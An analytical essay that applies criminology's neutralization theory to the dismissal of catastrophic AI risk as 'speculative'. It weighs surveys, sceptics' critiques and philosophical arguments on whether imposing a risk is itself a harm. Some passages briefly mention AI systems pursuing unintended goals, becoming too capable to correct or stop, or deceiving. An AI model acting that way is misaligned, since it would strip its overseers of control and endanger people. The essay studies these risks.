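# Denial of injury when AI harms are probabilistic, future and unattributable

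## Denial of injury and denial of the victim

Denial of injury is the claim or feeling that an act does no real harm. In denial of the victim, a related excuse, the person who acts believes those he hurts deserve it, or loses sight of them because they are absent, unknown or abstract. Both terms come from criminology, where Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, used them to explain how teenagers who accept the law can still break it. They called such excuses neutralizations, meaning justifications that suspend the force of a norm the speaker otherwise accepts and so make it easier to break.

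Criminologists have since extended the idea from teenage car thieves to tobacco companies, soldiers and governments that abuse human rights. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some people who build AI systems, and many who study them, think the technology could cause an enormous number of deaths. A frequent answer is that the danger is speculative, hypothetical or yet to materialise. That can be a fair reading of weak evidence, but it can also help developers excuse their conduct, as "I didn't really hurt anybody" does for a boy who has taken a car. The two uses are hard to tell apart because the words are the same.

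### Why people break rules they believe in

Sykes and Matza took up a question from the philosopher Morris Cohen about why people violate laws in which they believe. The leading account of juvenile delinquency at the time, which the sociologist Albert Cohen had set out two years earlier, left no room for this question. It held that delinquents belong to a subculture that inverts the values of respectable society, so a boy who steals is following his own norms. Sykes and Matza thought this account fitted delinquents badly. Many felt guilt or shame when the police caught them, whereas someone who believed in theft would feel indignant or martyred. They often admired honest people. They also refused to rob certain people, such as friends, though someone who thinks stealing is good has no reason to spare anyone. And they had grown up exposed to conventional opinion, since even families involved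 in crime tended to agree that delinquency was wrong. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence on guilt was clinical or impressionistic.

Their own answer starts from the fact that most norms have exceptions. The rule against killing does not apply to an enemy soldier in battle, but it applies again once he is a prisoner. In criminal law, such exceptions take the form of defences such as necessity, insanity and self-defence. On this view, a delinquent adds defences that he considers valid but a court would not. He still accepts the norm but concludes that it does not cover what he is about to do.

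Sykes and Matza held that justifications can also come before an act and make it possible, whereas other writers had treated them as something people produce afterwards to ward off blame. Someone about to steal expects disapproval, both his own and that of people he respects, and this ordinarily holds him back. If he has a justification ready, he can deflect the disapproval and steal without much damage to his self-image. This does not always work, and delinquents who use the techniques often feel guilty anyway. Some delinquents do not need the techniques because they have no tie to conventional norms and so have nothing to neutralize.

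Neutralization theory applies only to people who accept the norm they are breaking. *From “We Didn’t Do It” to “We’ve Learned Our Lesson”* (Schoultz and Flyghed, 2019), a study of how companies answer accusations of crime, likewise holds that people who have come to see a practice as normal have no need to excuse it. An AI developer who openly holds that a small chance of disaster is acceptable given the benefits is disagreeing about the norm, so it would be a mistake to call that a neutralization.

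### The two denials, and a third to keep apart from them

Sykes and Matza listed five techniques. Besides denial of injury and denial of the victim, they are denial of responsibility, condemnation of the condemners (turning attention to the faults of those who disapprove) and appeal to higher loyalties (breaking the law for the sake of friends or a gang).

In denial of injury, the delinquent judges his act by "whether or not anyone has clearly been hurt", as Sykes and Matza put it. A vandal calls the damage mischief and says the owners can afford it. A car thief says he borrowed the car, and boys in a gang fight say it was a private quarrel between willing parties. Lawyers distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are merely illegal, and the delinquent puts his own act in the second group. Sykes and Matza had in mind a hazy feeling that the act does no great harm, which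 he need not argue for. They noted that respectable adults sometimes share this feeling, for instance about truancy or pranks. The word "clearly" matters because a harm can be real but hard to see, and the harder it is to see, the easier it is to feel that there is no harm.

An offender who denies the victim may admit the harm. He may claim that the victim deserved it, because the shopkeeper is crooked or the teacher unfair, and see himself as an avenger. Or he may be only dimly aware that there is a victim. Sykes and Matza suggested that this awareness weakens when the offender does not know his victim, never comes face to face with him or thinks of him only as "a vague abstraction", which is common in crimes against property. They reasoned that a norm guides conduct only when something activates it, such as the thought of how other people would react, and that this may never happen when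 the offender has no victim in mind. They offered this as a possibility, in a few sentences, and did not test it.

The form of victim denial that matters for an AI catastrophe is the one in which the victims fade from mind, since hardly anyone says that the people who would die deserve to. These people could live anywhere, nobody can list them, and some do not exist yet. More evidence of danger may not affect a person who has never pictured them, because he has made no claim that evidence could refute, unlike someone who says "this will hurt nobody."

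Suppose a solvent that a factory drains into the ground will seep into a town's wells and cause cancers there in twenty years. A manager who denies the injury says that such small traces never made anyone ill. If he denies the victim, he accepts the risk assessment's figure of one extra cancer for every thousand residents but never thinks of the people who will get sick. In the avenging sense of this denial, he might say that people who buy cheap houses beside a chemical plant know what they are getting. If he denies responsibility, he accepts that real people will get cancer but says that head office chose the solvent or that the regulator approved the drain. Sykes and Matza described denial of responsibility as breaking the link between the person and the act, and denial of injury as breaking the link between the act and its consequences.

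The manager might be right, since some traces are harmless. Sykes and Matza wrote that they were concerned with how denial of responsibility deflects blame, not with whether it is valid. A speaker can use a true statement to avoid looking further, and a false statement can be an honest mistake. Showing that "the danger is speculative" serves as an excuse therefore doesn't show that the danger is real.

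### Probabilistic, future, unattributable

Harms can be hard to see for different reasons. A harm is probabilistic if, at the time of the act, it may or may not happen. It is future if it would happen long after the act. It is unattributable if nobody can trace it to a particular act or actor, even if its general cause is known.

These properties are independent of one another. A driver who runs a red light risks a harm that is only probabilistic, because any crash would happen immediately and could be traced to the driver. An engineer who knowingly approves a dam that is certain to collapse in forty years causes a harm that is only future, because the collapse is certain and the engineer's signature is on the drawings. When smoke from thirty factories fills a valley and puts residents in hospital, the harm is certain and present, but no doctor can tell which factory's smoke made which patient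 ill.

The solvent's harm is in the future, and it may also be unattributable if other plants pollute the same wells. Whether it is probabilistic depends on whether we consider one resident or all of them. Suppose ten thousand people drink the water and each has an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of cancer. Any one of them will very probably avoid a cancer caused by the water, but the expected number of extra cancers is ten. If the cases are independent, the chance of no extra cancers is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. "It may never happen" is therefore a very poor argument for the manager, even though a resident could fairly say it about her own case.

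Some of these properties encourage more than one kind of denial. Uncertainty encourages denial of injury. Delay does too, because for twenty years there is no injury to see, and it also keeps the victims out of sight. A harm that no one can trace mostly encourages denial of responsibility, but it also weakens awareness of the victim, because no patient can show that a particular factory made her ill.

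### Whether the excuse comes first

Ljubičić, Ignjatović and Ilić (2018) surveyed all 153 young offenders in a Serbian correctional facility using 26 statements and found that most of them used justifications of this kind for their conduct. The survey included only offenders, so it cannot show that they use these justifications more than other people do. The researchers also report that earlier studies found a positive but generally weak correlation between rationalizing and delinquency.

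A correlation between excuses and offending does not show which came first. Ljubičić and colleagues, following the criminologist Robert Agnew, object that excuses cannot explain an offence if offenders think of them only afterwards. Agnew's own study over time nonetheless found that rationalization was a significant factor in later violence. Schoultz and Flyghed cite a 2005 review by Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes, who saw very little evidence that people neutralize before a crime and doubted that anyone could reliably collect such evidence, which would require recording people's thoughts before they offend.

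The next best thing is to question the same young people repeatedly, but researchers who have done so disagree about whether neutralization leads to delinquency or follows from it. Morris and Copes (*Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship*, 2012) used one cohort of a Denver survey and found that accepting neutralizations predicted delinquency better than delinquency predicted accepting them, though many of the effects varied with the type of offence. Topalli, Higgins and Copes (*A Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, 2014) followed juveniles from age 12 to 16 and also reported that neutralizing had a causal effect on delinquency. Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (*Rationalizing Delinquency*, 2014) studied 626 young people in New Hampshire and found that behaviour affected attitudes much more than the reverse. Ribeaud and Eisner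 (*The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression*, 2015) surveyed 1,032 children at about 11 and again at nearly 14, and found almost no effect across the interval in either direction. Within the same period, neutralization and aggression were closely linked, with effects about equal in both directions.

None of these studies settles the matter. Rebellon and colleagues measured attitudes toward delinquency, which are broader than excuses, since a boy can approve of theft without needing an excuse for it. Ribeaud and Eisner found a near-zero result over an interval of more than two years, which is very long for a process that may take seconds, so their result is little evidence about what happens just before an act. The young people whom Topalli and colleagues followed fell into four groups that stayed stable for years, which looks as much like a lasting trait as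 like something a person does before an offence.

The claim that excuses cause a first offence is unproven. The weaker claim that they help people keep offending seems more plausible, and Maruna and Copes leaned toward it. It is also the relevant claim for companies that build one AI system after another, because an excuse somebody forms after one release is already in place before the next. Schoultz and Flyghed add that inner psychology matters less in organisations, because a company's public account of itself influences other people and the company's later conduct whether or not any employee believes it. They base this on earlier literature and on three Swedish oil, paper and telecoms companies accused of wrongdoing. Applying their argument to AI developers is an analogy, though a closer one than applying results about 13-year-olds.

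### Where the two denials sit among other excuses

Researchers have named so many neutralization techniques since 1957 that the lists overlap. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018) gathered 1,251 examples from the literature and sorted them into four categories: distorting the facts, negating the norm, blaming the circumstances and hiding behind oneself. The categories are ordered by how many options a person has left if the excuse fails. Someone who fails to deny the facts can still dispute the norm or blame the circumstances, but by the time they plead a bad character they have come close to admitting guilt. Each category has three techniques, and each technique has five subtechniques, for a total of sixty subtechniques. In a small check, nine academics and practitioners placed thirty examples among the sixty. They chose the same subtechnique as Kaptein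 and van Helvoort in 85% of cases, and the same broader technique in 93%.

Denial of injury belongs to the first category, as a denial of consequences, and denial of responsibility covers the last two. Denial of the victim is split between two categories. The example of soldiers who do not see the faces and bodies of the people they kill falls under "distorting the facts", while the claim that suckers deserve to be cheated falls under "negating the norm". This split seems right, since the first sense concerns what a person perceives and the second concerns what he thinks is just.

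Some of the examples resemble how people talk about uncertain dangers. Smokers in a 1974 study said that nobody had really proven the link with lung cancer. Tanning bed users expected a cure to be available if they got skin cancer. Kaptein and van Helvoort also include an excuse from the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman, in which people admit that an outcome is possible but say that its probability cannot be calculated. They classify this excuse as imperfect knowledge, which they group with the denials of responsibility.

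But for some dangers the probability really is incalculable, and the model is less useful for these than it appears. Its first category is "distorting the facts", so anyone using it must already know that a claim is false, or at least slanted, before placing it there. The evidence against cigarettes was strong by 1974, but a doctor who called the link unproven in 1930 was describing the state of research. Classifying "AI catastrophe is speculative" would require first judging the evidence and what the speaker means by "speculative".

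Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Those who warn of it usually worry that people could deliberately use AI to do great harm, for instance to design a pathogen or bring down power grids, or that developers could train a system that pursues goals they did not intend and becomes too capable for them to correct or stop. "Existential risk" is the part that involves extinction or permanent loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, and people who take the possibility seriously differ widely over how likely it is and how soon it could come. The solvent gives ten thousand people separate small chances of cancer, so somebody will almost certainly fall ill. Everyone shares the risk of a single AI catastrophe, so either a great many people die together or nobody does.

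## What it means to call a catastrophe speculative

When a factory contaminates a town's water, evidence builds up over the years because doctors can count the early cancers and compare them with the forecast. A single AI catastrophe would provide no such count beforehand. People who argue about it have to rely on theory, tests of existing systems and judgement, so it is natural to call the danger speculative. People can use the word to make at least five claims: that the harm has not happened, that it is improbable, that nobody has a well-founded probability for it, that nobody has specified a mechanism, and that it is not a fit basis for action.

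Calling a catastrophe speculative can mean that it has never happened, that it is unlikely, that no one knows how it would happen, or that its odds can't be estimated. These claims are largely independent. No asteroid has killed a million people in recorded history, and one is very unlikely to do so next year. Yet astronomers understand how it would happen and can estimate the odds, and governments pay them to keep watch.

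### Who makes which claim

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", using a dismissive name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he argued that five American companies were competing closely, that none had ended up with all the power, and that models still needed people to set their goals and check their output. This evidence is a reasonable test of the forecast that one company would dominate by mid-2025, and that forecast was wrong. But it has little bearing on the fear that AI will help a terrorist design a pathogen in 2029, because that fear doesn't depend on how many companies led the field in 2025. Sacks also acknowledged that the situation "could change".

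Calling the catastrophe improbable is a stronger claim than calling it speculative, because it requires at least a rough probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is improbable in the ordinary sense, but with eight billion people alive it amounts to 240 million expected deaths.

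Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk in *AI going rogue?*, object to such figures altogether. They think the numbers in this literature look far more precise and objective than the reasoning behind them allows. This complaint is hard to combine with the claim that a catastrophe is improbable, because a person cannot consistently hold that nobody has any idea what the probability is and also that it is low.

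After a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said in September 2026 that he knew of no realistic scenario in which it would kill all humans. He did consider cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. His doubt is only about extinction, so his statement would still be true if an engineered pandemic killed fifty million people, which would be a catastrophe.

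Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, responded to the same warning by saying it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He added that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could mitigate the potential harms. Michael therefore accepted that there were potential harms but rejected alarm as a guide to policy. Many people in his own field seem to disagree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training advanced models, supported the survey.

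Opponents of California's SB 1047 had also questioned whether such dangers justify action. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to test advanced models for safety, set up an oversight board and made companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues report the criticism that proposals of this kind steer American policy toward speculative threats and away from problems that AI is already causing. They also quote a description of the bill as covering models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It can be reasonable to regulate things that nobody has built, as building codes do for planned houses. The objection also has to assume that political attention is so limited that work on future dangers crowds out work on present ones. That may be true of legislatures, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

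It is hard to argue with someone who moves between these claims without noticing. Suppose a critic says that no AI catastrophe has ever happened. Someone points out that this is true of every new kind of disaster until it occurs, and the critic replies that this one is very unlikely. When asked how unlikely, he says that nobody can know, which contradicts his previous answer.

### From "it has not happened" to "no one is injured"

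The absence of a catastrophe so far can seem to justify a denial of injury, by an argument that people rarely spell out:

1. An AI catastrophe has not happened.
2. An act injures someone only if the harm it threatens has already happened.
3. Therefore, building these AI systems injures no one.

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, but the principle that only past harm counts is false. If a dam is certain to collapse in its fortieth year, approving it was harmful even though nobody is hurt before then. The absence of a catastrophe so far shows only that no one has yet been injured by one. To conclude that the conduct is harmless, the speaker must also assume that no catastrophe will happen later, which is the point in dispute. Even if none does, the conclusion depends on exposure to danger not being an injury in itself, and some philosophers hold that it is.

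Years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the danger is small, as a weaker version of the argument holds, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the danger. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year or 0.01% a year. The probability of four years without one is 0.99^4, or about 96.1%, at the higher figure and 0.9999^4, or about 99.96%, at the lower. After four such years, by Bayes' rule, this person's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 0.961/(0.961 + 0.9996), or about 49%.

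This calculation favors the argument by assuming that the risk is the same every year. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, and a weaker system's safe record is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe. The safe record so far would be much stronger evidence against somebody who had predicted with high confidence that disaster would happen by a certain date.

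### From "no reliable probability" to "no reason for restraint"

Another argument starts from ignorance:

1. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe.
2. A danger gives a reason for restraint only if somebody has a reliable probability for it.
3. Therefore, the danger of an AI catastrophe gives no reason for restraint.

The factual premise is again right, or close to it, but the principle would rule out a good deal of ordinary prudence. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes what the US government asks of insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, a car bomb scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a specified street corner in Atlanta, with a wind of five to ten miles an hour from the southwest. Each company must estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No attack like this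 has occurred, so nobody has a reliable frequency for them, but an insurer that refused to think about them would be reckless.

People can often decide whether to take a precaution without a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. If the precaution costs C and the disaster would cost L, the precaution reduces expected losses by more than it costs when it lowers the probability of disaster by more than C/L. For example, a $100 million programme of safety tests against a $100 billion disaster is worth buying if it cuts the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. That is a tenth of the risk if the risk is 1%, and one two-hundredth of it if the risk is 20%. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 20% may still be confident that the tests would cut it by more than 0.1 points.

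The principle has more force against expensive restraint. A halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion would not be worth it to prevent a $100 billion disaster, even if the disaster were otherwise certain. It might be worth it to prevent a much larger disaster, but that would depend heavily on the disaster's probability. Sceptics are also right that if no evidence were needed, anyone with a frightening story could demand that an industry stop. So some version of the principle is right, perhaps that more expensive restraints should require stronger evidence. But that version would still allow testing, reporting and preparation on quite modest evidence, so the lack of a reliable probability is not a good reason to reject them.

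### The sceptics' best case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to the catastrophic view. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. It distinguishes inventing a new method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each step has its own speed limit, so a jump in what models can do in a laboratory need not produce a jump in their effects on society, and institutions have time to adapt. They expect people to stay in control of advanced AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

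"AI as Normal Technology" goes further than calling the danger speculative. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse, so restraint would have victims too. It expects AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. It proposes making reduced uncertainty a major policy goal and relying mainly on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover, to deal with catastrophic risks.

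Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. The median outcome can be benign even when there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster, so their forecast could be correct and people could still be right to worry about catastrophe. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about deliberate attacks than about economic upheaval, because an attacker does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology.

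Bareis and colleagues attack the arguments for catastrophe more directly. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, found 188 articles, and kept the 81 that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. Bareis and colleagues found that many papers assumed AI would become conscious or autonomous without showing how, few clearly defined artificial general intelligence, and almost none discussed what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and political conditions. Many nonetheless gave probabilities and dates. One paper suggested that language agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Another put the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years at 5% and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed.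 Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers give the people who publish them the authority of experts and make action seem imperative.

This is good criticism, and figures like 0.05% are hard to trace to a source. But the review shows that a body of literature argues badly, and a badly argued conclusion can still be true. Its sample also leaves out most of the debate. Bareis and colleagues note that publications without peer review dominate the discussion, and their search ended in 2024. Some of the faults they find also don't affect the danger. For example, a system does not have to be conscious to help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. Their conclusion that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise goes beyond what a reading of 81 papers can support.

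### What the experts estimate

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the likelihood of these dangers. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, those who knew the area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that nobody takes additional precautions and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

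Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With precautions, five risks remained above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend | about 17% | 9% |
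| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Sacks had cited vigorous competition as a reason for comfort, but as the last row shows, these experts thought it could lead developers to release unsafe systems.

The table is easy to overinterpret. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or less tangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If we value a life at $10 million, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected an expensive wave of cybercrime and one who expected a pandemic could have given the same answer, and we can't tell from the averages how many had mass death in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also note that people who agree to join a study of AI risks may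 be more worried than other experts, and that each participant rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be especially concerned.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Part of the gap exists because the tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people. The choice of participants may also explain part of it, because research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

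For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, most of whom do not specialise in risk. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. A later wave of the survey, from 2024, reached 1,580 researchers, and Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of them put the chance at 10% or more.

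The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Even before the event began, their average answer was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years later, so the comparison is better evidence about audiences than about AI.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection to the survey by Grace and colleagues. They say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control,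 which overlaps with the fear of catastrophe. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%.

These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, because the two surveys measured different things. Someone can believe that there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry most about fake news, which is already here, so we can't infer from someone's biggest worry how likely they think extinction is. But O'Donovan and colleagues do show that few AI researchers put extinction at the top of their list, so it is wrong to suggest that the whole field is consumed by this fear.

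### Estimates without a list of outcomes

All these surveys face a problem that better sampling would not fix. Probabilities have to be assigned to specific outcomes, and nobody can list all the possible outcomes of AI. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage is and how to detect it, and is unsure only how often it will occur. The economist Frank Knight used the term "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI the list itself is incomplete, so probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning.

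If p is the probability that at least one of the catastrophes on a list occurs, then the probability that some catastrophe occurs, listed or not, is at least p, because leaving catastrophes off the list can only make the total too low. But the estimates for the listed catastrophes may be wrong, and a vivid story can easily make them too high. We also can't get p by adding up the figures in the Delphi study. Its risks overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could fall under two headings, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

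We also cannot check the experts' track record. When a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, we can look at all the days on which she said so and see whether it rained on about a fifth of them. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A government cannot use the surveys to establish that the true figure is 12% rather than 2%. As evidence of belief, though, the surveys are useful because they show that more than a fringe takes the danger seriously, which dangers informed people consider worse, and whether those people expect precautions to help.

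Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to improve on such estimates. One team writes detailed scenarios of things that could go wrong, and insurance underwriters then assign each scenario a probability and a cost. The underwriters work separately because people who have written a gripping story are poor judges of its likelihood. In their model, repeating this process gradually identifies events that nobody had imagined, so the estimates no longer depend only on past disasters. The procedure can also reduce people's fears, since a detailed scenario shows all the steps that would have to succeed.

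Investigations of this kind sometimes support the sceptics. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise that the research organisation RAND published in 2024, in which teams role-played planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, though this result applies only to the models of that time.

### The climate precedent

Nobody seems to have systematically coded statements about AI catastrophe as neutralizations. The closest study is McKie's *Climate Change Counter Movement Neutralization Techniques* (2018), which analysed 805 statements from 465 organisations in 53 countries that oppose action on climate change. McKie compared an early statement from each organisation with a more recent one, usually from 2015, and recorded which of Sykes and Matza's neutralization techniques each statement contained.

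McKie found that denial of injury was common, with 177 claims that human activity does no significant harm to the climate and 103 that more carbon dioxide would be good for us, for instance by helping plants grow. Claims that there are no victims appeared only 49 times, and no organisation claimed that the victims deserved it. The most common technique was condemnation of the condemners, such as calling environmentalists a religious movement, with 517 cases. Appeals to higher loyalties, mostly to economic development, came next with 383.

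The low count for denial of the victim is not reassuring, because an organisation that loses sight of the victims has no reason to mention them, which leaves no statement to code. Some of the coding is also debatable. McKie's example of victim denial is a statement that satellites and balloons had detected no warming, which is a claim about temperature. When McKie and a colleague coded the same ten statements, their agreement score was 67.9%, though a test with ten students gave 82.8%. McKie also notes that the study cannot show whether organisations adopted these arguments before a particular policy decision or in response to it.

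McKie could rely on a scientific consensus, which is the most important difference from AI. McKie codes "humans are not the cause" as a denial because the evidence that they are is overwhelming. There is no such consensus about AI, so coding every use of "speculative" as a denial of injury would assume what is still in dispute.

Attacks on the people who give warnings may carry over better, because we can recognise them without knowing who is right. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks accusing a "doomer industrial complex" of using fear to win favourable regulation. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else, and that the real counter-argument concerns this framing rather than the probabilities. Such accusations can be true, and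 a company's motives are a good reason to check its claims, but not a substitute for checking them. Alexander replies that many of the worried researchers have no ties to the companies, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed.

### Telling denial from assessment

Since the words are the same in both cases, the best evidence is how a speaker handles the uncertainty. Someone assessing a danger should be willing to give a probability or a range, or explain why neither is possible. Bareis and colleagues give no figure, but they argue at length that figures in this area mislead. Michael's remark about a "doom loop" contains neither a figure nor a reason for withholding one, but he made it at a conference, and it would be unfair to judge everything he thinks by it. People who warn of catastrophe should meet the same standard,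 and a figure of 50% needs at least as much explanation as one of 1%.

Someone who would call a danger speculative whatever the tests found is no longer using the word to describe the evidence, so it is also worth asking what would change the speaker's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this well by offering predictions that could show that AI is not behaving like a normal technology. Marcus's doubt is open to correction too, since somebody could show him a realistic scenario.

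It also matters whether people who call a danger speculative try to find out if it is real. In 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had told AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. People who thought the danger unproven had, if anything, more reason to want those results. In spring 2026, according to Platformer, Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at exploiting software flaws that the administration began to discuss a formal review of new models. Officials should change their minds when evidence arrives, but the administration had earlier given up one way of getting that evidence sooner. In September 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until someone had investigated the departing researcher's claims. He was calling for an investigation, though he aimed it more at the company's share sale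 than at the danger.

The same scepticism should apply to benefits. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That transformation was also a forecast, yet Vance treated it as a reason to hold back regulation while dismissing safety worries as "hand-wringing". Someone who counts the cures and growth that AI may bring, but not the deaths because they are hypothetical, is not applying a consistent standard of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor are more consistent because they reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts, and Bareis and colleagues are as suspicious of the industry's promises as of its warnings.

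## Whether exposure to a risk is itself an injury

If no AI catastrophe ever happens, most people will say the danger hurt nobody. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think putting a person in danger can set back her interests even when she comes away unhurt.

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The chamber is empty, and the woman never plays again. Suppose the housemate never finds out. The woman has imposed a pure risk, meaning one that never turns into the harm it threatened. Nearly everyone thinks she did something seriously wrong, but it is much less clear that she harmed her housemate.

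On the usual test, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. The sleeper wakes healthy, rested and unafraid, just as she would have if her housemate had stayed in bed. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, prefers to compare a person's condition with what it was before the act, which gives the same result here. Anyone who thinks the shooter harmed her must identify some way her life went worse without her noticing. A life may go worse unnoticed, as when a man's friends secretly despise him.

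Whether risk is a harm has practical consequences. John Stuart Mill held that only harm to others can justify restricting a person's liberty, and people who sue for negligence usually have to show that they suffered a harm. If risk is a harm, both rules already cover the shooter, but otherwise we need another explanation of why anyone may stop her. Bowen admits that counting risk as a harm would make moral and legal theory easier, though this is no evidence that risk is a harm.

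### Three arguments that risk harms

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, uses the name "Harm View" for the position that imposing a pure risk is wrong because being at risk is itself harmful. One argument for it, from Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, starts from what people want:

1. People prefer not to face an unwanted chance of harm, and they have a legitimate interest in avoiding it.
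2. Anyone who thwarts that preference, or sets back that interest, leaves the person worse off.
3. The shooter does this to the sleeper.
4. Therefore, the shooter harms the sleeper.

The sleeper doesn't have to know about the risk to be harmed by it, since a desire can go unfulfilled without the person finding out. A woman who wants a faithful husband does not get what she wants if he is having an affair, however well he hides it. Finkelstein also treats risk as a fact about the world, such as how often a revolver with one bullet fires, rather than as somebody's guess.

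The legal philosopher John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead. He starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's premise that people can direct their own lives only if they have enough worthwhile options, and adds that risk takes options away. Someone who lays a trap on a path removes a walker's option of going that way safely, even if she takes another route and never learns of the trap. If less autonomy makes a person's life worse, the trap has harmed her. Oberdiek calls this kind of setback nonmaterial because it affects neither her body nor her experience.

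Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, doubts that the loss of options explains what is bad about shooting at people. In one of Oberdiek's examples, a bullet whizzes past a man's head, and a step to the left would have killed him. Placani points out that a victim of attempted murder would complain that someone had tried to kill her, not that she had lost the option of stepping left. Placani therefore bases her own argument on dignity. She holds that everyone has a core interest in being treated as a moral equal. A person who sets out to harm someone treats her as a target and denies her that standing, which sets back her interest even if the attempt fails and she never learns of it. This argument also covers a person in a coma, who has few options to lose.

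Placani defends this conclusion only for risks that people impose without the victim's consent and in order to do harm. She contrasts these with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. She thinks reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, but does not try to determine which ones do. If the sleeper's housemate wanted only the thrill of the game, she resembles Martin more than a murderer, so even the standard example may fall outside the part of the theory that Placani develops.

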